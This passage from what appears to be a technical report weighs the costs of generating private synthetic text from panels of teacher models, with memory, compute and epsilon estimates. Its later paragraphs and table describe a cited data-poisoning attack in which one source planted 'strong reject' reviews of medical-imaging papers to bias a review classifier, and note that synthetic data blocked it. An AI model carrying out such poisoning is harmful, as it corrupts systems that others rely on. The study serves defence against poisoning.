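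Memory becomes a problem with 1,000 separately trained teachers. A model with eight billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 of them take 16 terabytes. Teachers that share one base model and add 20 million weights each would take about 56 gigabytes altogether.

If the teachers split one dataset, training all of them takes about as much computation as training one model on the whole dataset. If each of the 1,000 teachers needs its own full dataset, training them takes 1,000 times as much.

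The arrangements that use little memory all rely on a shared model, so they do not limit that model's own traits. Panels that mix base models need much more memory.

Complexity can also lead to implementation errors. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a study of PATE-based image and table generators in which mistakes in several implementations weakened the privacy guarantee. They also report that ordinary private training produced better images than the PATE-style generators.

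### Costs with the teacher as the privacy unit

The quality figures for private prompts do not carry over directly to a fixed panel of teachers, because those methods use new prompts for every text. *InvisibleInk* used 31 hospital records for each summary, so its 1,000 summaries could use up to 31,000 records. If a fixed panel wrote all 1,000 summaries, one budget would have to cover 1,000 times as many tokens. With the same clipping and temperature, the panel would need about 32 times as many teachers, or 980 instead of 31.

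That estimate is for an epsilon of 10, at which one teacher could still raise a trait from 12% to 92%. Lowering that maximum to 17% requires an epsilon of 1 and about 8,600 teachers. In return, the text would match the real summaries about six MAUVE points better than the public model's text does, if trained teachers behave like prompts. Extending the guarantee to cover replacing a teacher, as well as removing one, would double both numbers.

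Pang and colleagues come closest to measuring the drawbacks of protecting against a bad source. They divided a set of peer reviews among three sources. One source added 45 reviews of papers about medical images, all labelled "strong reject", to teach a classifier to reject such papers. When the classifier was trained directly on this data, the attack succeeded in all 60 tests. It never succeeded when the classifier was trained on 2,000 synthetic reviews made from averaged embeddings, with or without added noise.

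| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews without the attack | 47.8% | 0% |
| Original reviews with the attack | 48.8% | 100% |
| Synthetic reviews, no noise | 39.9% | 0% |
| Synthetic reviews, epsilon 1 | 37.7% | 0% |

Rewriting the reviews lowered accuracy by about eight points, and adding noise lowered it by about two more. So little noise was enough with only three sources because Pang and colleagues used Data-Specific Indistinguishability, a weaker guarantee than differential privacy. It requires only enough noise to hide the removal of the reviews a source actually supplied, so it does not limit the effect a different source could have had in its place.

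The protected unit is also only one source's reviews within a single group of similar reviews with the same rating, so a source with reviews in many groups can influence many averages at once. The attack was visible in the topics and labels, and the experiment did not test for hidden traits. A public diffusion model writes all the text, so any hidden signal in a source's choice of words would probably be lost, but the student could still inherit the diffusion model's own traits.
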